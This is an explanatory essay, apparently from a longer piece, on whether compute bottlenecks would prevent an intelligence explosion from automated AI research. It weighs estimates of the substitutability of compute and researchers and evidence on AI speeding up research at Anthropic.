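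The commenter who had raised the uneven growth of the inputs also proposed a thought experiment about a company with OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. The commenter argued that, by symmetry, a company whose staff were all as good as OpenAI's best and thought ten times faster should progress perhaps ten times faster, since it would be surprising if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the human level.

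A CES function doesn't have this symmetry. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, cutting effective labour to about 1/32 of its present level makes research ten times slower, but multiplying it by 32 makes research only about three times faster. The thought experiment therefore gives someone who already accepts the formula little reason to change their mind. It is stronger as a challenge to explain why the curve should bend so close to the present level of labour.

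Davidson replied that AI companies want more of both researchers and compute. They pay high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless. (Other commenters questioned how much can be inferred from salaries, partly because well-known researchers also attract investors.) A company that chooses how much to spend on each input would also tend to avoid spending so that one of them added nothing, which makes the bend less of a coincidence. But on the near-frontier version with a strongly negative ρ, the aliens would have almost no use for more compute. Davidson found that hard to accept, because they could still run automated searches over many designs or run every experiment at full scale. He said the aliens were probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one.

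The choice of scarce input also affects whether ρ below 0 prevents an explosion. In a later exchange, Davidson argued that if algorithms make both AI researchers and experiments more efficient, the two inputs can grow together, and progress can explode even with ρ below 0. Whitfill worked through the mathematics, agreed, and said it had updated his view. In his version, an algorithm improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is its current efficiency, φ measures how past progress affects the next improvement, F is the combined research input, and λ measures how well extra input turns into progress. If φ + λ is above 1 for both kinds of efficiency, progress explodes whether the inputs are complements or substitutes.

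This way out is unavailable when the input is near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms raise the effective compute available for experiments and the effective compute in the largest training run by the same factor, which cancels out of E. The one remaining option Davidson saw was for developers to stop making their largest models more capable for a time. Each gain in efficiency would then reduce the compute needed for training runs and free it for more experiments of the same relative size, though he expected this to work only for a while.

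## What the evidence from AI research shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ from the behaviour of AI companies instead of factories. It compares how much computing power companies used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The further companies shifted towards compute, the higher the estimate of σ.

### Estimating σ from company budgets

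If each company gets its research done as cheaply as possible, the CES function implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of computation. The slope of the line is σ.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They involve a good deal of guesswork. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. The research compute figures are the least reliable. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

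With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58. That makes compute and researchers strong substitutes, with ρ at about 0.6 and no ceiling on progress from adding researchers alone. When the input was instead the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

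The two results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment of a given size relative to the largest runs rose. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the price is measured per unit of computation, that growing share implies that companies were substituting towards compute as it got cheaper, so σ is above 1. If it is measured per near-frontier experiment, companies were spending more of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which implies that they struggled to do without it and that σ is below 1.

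Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to pick one. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the slope, but the slope changed a great deal. They also acknowledged that when both versions are wrong, the extra variable can make the estimate worse.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute causes a bigger problem for the near-frontier version, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices, and not on how many experiments companies chose to run. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which makes the fit look better than it is. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed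 over time.

A commenter pointed out that their method also puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. The reply was that understating compute by the same proportion everywhere does not change the slope. That is true, but an error this large makes it harder to believe that the proportion is the same everywhere.

### The correction for better algorithms

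The raw-compute estimate also left out Davidson's point that better algorithms get more useful computation from the same chips, so it understated how quickly useful computation was getting cheaper. In the same online discussion, the researchers re-estimated σ, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, and got 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10.

Taken at face value, that estimate implies a ρ of about −0.12. The ceiling on research speed is then about 270 times today's pace if α is 0.5, but only about 25 times if α is 0.67. At two standard errors below the estimate, σ is 0.69 and the ceiling is about 5 times today's pace with α at 0.5, close to the cap that sceptics took from manufacturing. At two standard errors above it, σ is 1.09 and there is no ceiling. The estimate is therefore consistent with both a severe bottleneck and Cobb-Douglas.

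The corrected figure is probably also too low. When algorithms become twice as efficient, useful computation costs half as much, and each chip supplies twice as much of it. The equation in the reply adjusts the price but not the quantity. Efficiency gains don't change what a company spends on chips, so compute's share of the budget still rose while its price fell, and the adjusted price fell faster. For the share to rise as the price falls, σ must be above 1. If steady trends account for most of both estimates, adjusting the quantity as well gives a σ of roughly 1.5.

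Even that wouldn't show that chips can replace researchers. Compute's share of budgets may have grown because AI research changed in ways that made large experiments more valuable, whatever the price of compute. Such a change would look like easy substitution in the regression.

### From the ceiling to an explosion

A value of σ doesn't by itself show whether AI progress would explode. Whitfill and Wu put the CES function inside the equation for algorithmic progress that Whitfill also used in his exchange with Davidson:

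Ȧ = θA^φ F^λ

Ȧ is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves, θ is a constant, and F is the output of the CES function. When φ is 1, a constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. When φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

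Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that cognitive labour grows in proportion to A. If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to A too. If σ is 1, F grows as A^(1 − α), and if σ is below 1, F approaches a ceiling. In each case Ȧ is eventually proportional to a power of A, and progress explodes if the exponent is above 1.

The last two columns of the table use φ = 2/3 and λ = 1, which match the diminishing returns assumed earlier.

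| σ | Condition for an explosion | Total exponent, α = 0.5 | Total exponent, α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

When σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ above 1, which is a very demanding condition. If φ were that high, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

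These conditions describe the very long run, and they exaggerate the difference between a σ of 1 and one slightly below it. With σ at 0.89, α at 0.5 and the same returns as in the table, progress would keep accelerating until AI labour had grown about 270-fold. That much growth could change the world a great deal before the ceiling mattered. With α at 0.67, progress wouldn't accelerate at all, so the weight on compute can matter as much as ρ.

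In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong objected that the CES function is static. It calculates the research done in one period from that period's inputs, whereas an explosion depends on whether discoveries make later research more productive. This is a fair criticism of any argument that rules out an explosion just because the ceiling is low. But ρ still matters, because an equation that tracks progress over time can use a CES function to calculate its research input, as Whitfill and Wu's model does.

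The objection matters most if better algorithms also stretch research compute. If they stretch it fully, φ + λ above 1 is enough for an explosion even when σ is below 1, as Whitfill agreed. The stretching could also be partial. Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of AI researchers brings s doublings in the number of useful experiments per chip, with s between 0 and 1. For σ below 1 the condition becomes

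φ + sλ > 1

With the returns assumed in the table, s would have to exceed one third. For near-frontier experiments, s is zero because training runs use up the gains.

Nobody has measured s. Experiments mostly involve training models, while using AI as a researcher means running models that are already trained. An algorithm that reduces the compute needed for one may do little to reduce it for the other. The largest advances in the University of Chicago review that Josephson reported needed a lot of compute, so s is probably low for the most important discoveries.

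### Estimates of the returns to research

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated how much progress AI companies get from extra research. They defined the returns as λ/(1 − φ), the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If the whole research input grew in proportion to efficiency, returns above 1 would be enough for an explosion.

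One method counts published papers as the research input and gives central estimates of returns above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though the uncertainty also includes values below 1. Another method uses OpenAI's growth after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. A two-thirds weight on compute gives returns just below 1.

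The weight comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, and including equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the midpoint, 67%, which is noticeably higher than the 0.5 that Davidson assumed. In competitive markets, compute's share equals α at today's mix of inputs, whatever σ is.

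Under Cobb-Douglas with fixed chips, only labour grows as AI improves, and it has a weight of one third in the research input. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimated returns by three, which puts every central estimate below 1, the threshold for an explosion. Complementarity between labour and chips would make an explosion harder still by capping the research input, but the central estimates rule one out even without that cap.

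In the Cobb-Douglas case, assuming that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same compute still doesn't produce an explosion. If algorithms have had this effect in the past, research input has grown faster than the raw figures suggest while yielding the same progress, so ideas must also have been getting harder to find faster. The two adjustments cancel exactly, and on the OpenAI figures with λ at 1, the total exponent is about 0.3 with or without them.

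The estimates still have serious weaknesses. Companies borrow ideas from academic researchers, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including them would raise the estimated returns. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of algorithmic progress rather than a figure for each year. They doubt that a formula designed for economies growing at a few per cent a year still works when research inputs grow a thousandfold.

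Proposed experiments could provide better evidence. A company could randomly give researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. The large-scale tests would be expensive, and only a few companies can afford a frontier training run.

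Differences in compute budgets would have to be very large to reveal ρ. With α at 0.67, researchers with a tenth of the usual compute would work at 21% of the normal pace if ρ were 0, and at 17% if it were −0.4. With a hundredth of the compute, the figures would be 4.6% and 2.3%. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a different complication, which would affect an experiment that added AI researchers instead. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, but a research project may divide into only so many useful tasks. If extra researchers stopped helping, the reason might be a lack of separate tasks rather than a lack of chips.

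### Models that allow for bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

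The simulation's result is compatible with Ho and Whitfill's pessimism about software alone. Ho and Whitfill keep the number of chips fixed, whereas in the simulation higher output pays for more research, and research in one sector makes research in others more productive. The condition that AI takes over tasks fast enough also concerns the bottleneck between tasks, not a shortage of experiments.

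The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. In this model, compute caps the speed of only part of research. The model first combines coding tasks using a ρ of −2, so the tasks AI can't yet do severely limit the gains from automating the others. It then combines coding labour with experiment compute, using a median ρ of −0.155. The maximum research speedup from unlimited coding labour has a 90% range of 2 to about 200 times.

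In the AI Futures model, research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, multiplies the output of the CES function, so AI with better judgement can keep speeding up research on the same chips. With forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, improvements in taste alone produce accelerating progress in 38% of simulations. Davidson's compute argument puts all cognitive labour inside the CES function, so the ceiling limits the gains from better judgement too. His preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, includes the AI Futures value, but the two models can give different results on whether an explosion is possible.

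### What companies' recent progress can reveal

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

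In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, a conclusion that Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

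In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI is helping researchers. If training compute grows at its usual rate, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which compute and labour matter equally, so labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. This implies that AI has multiplied labour four- to ninefold, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain of roughly twelvefold. This match does not establish that the substitution parameter, ρ, is close to zero.

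The match provides little evidence about ρ. The table shows how much labour would have to increase under other values of ρ, with research compute held fixed and without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| ρ | α | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
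| −0.4 | 0.5 | 5 times | 22 times |
| 0 | 0.67 | 8 times | 28 times |
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 12 times | 95 times |
| −0.4 | 0.67 | 27 times | impossible |

If ρ is −0.2, a twelvefold increase in labour would make algorithms improve twice as fast when α is 0.67 and three times as fast when α is 0.5. If ρ is −0.4 and α is 0.5, they would improve about 2.6 times as fast. All three speed-ups fit Cotra's range. Only the last row would conflict with a threefold speed-up, and only if research compute had grown no faster than before.

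Research compute probably did grow faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5 to double the pace of software progress, but if compute also doubled, doubling labour would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

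Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much went to research.

When compute and labour grow by the same factor, the CES function gives the same result for every ρ. If both quadruple, research input quadruples, whether they are perfect substitutes or must be used in fixed proportions. A company that keeps the two in balance could therefore accelerate without meeting a bottleneck, even if ρ were far below zero. Identifying ρ requires a period in which one input grows much faster than the other, for example because a company can't get more chips while its AI researchers keep improving.

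Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI does. Repeated reports from several companies could replace the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, and would show when the two research inputs, compute and labour, diverged.
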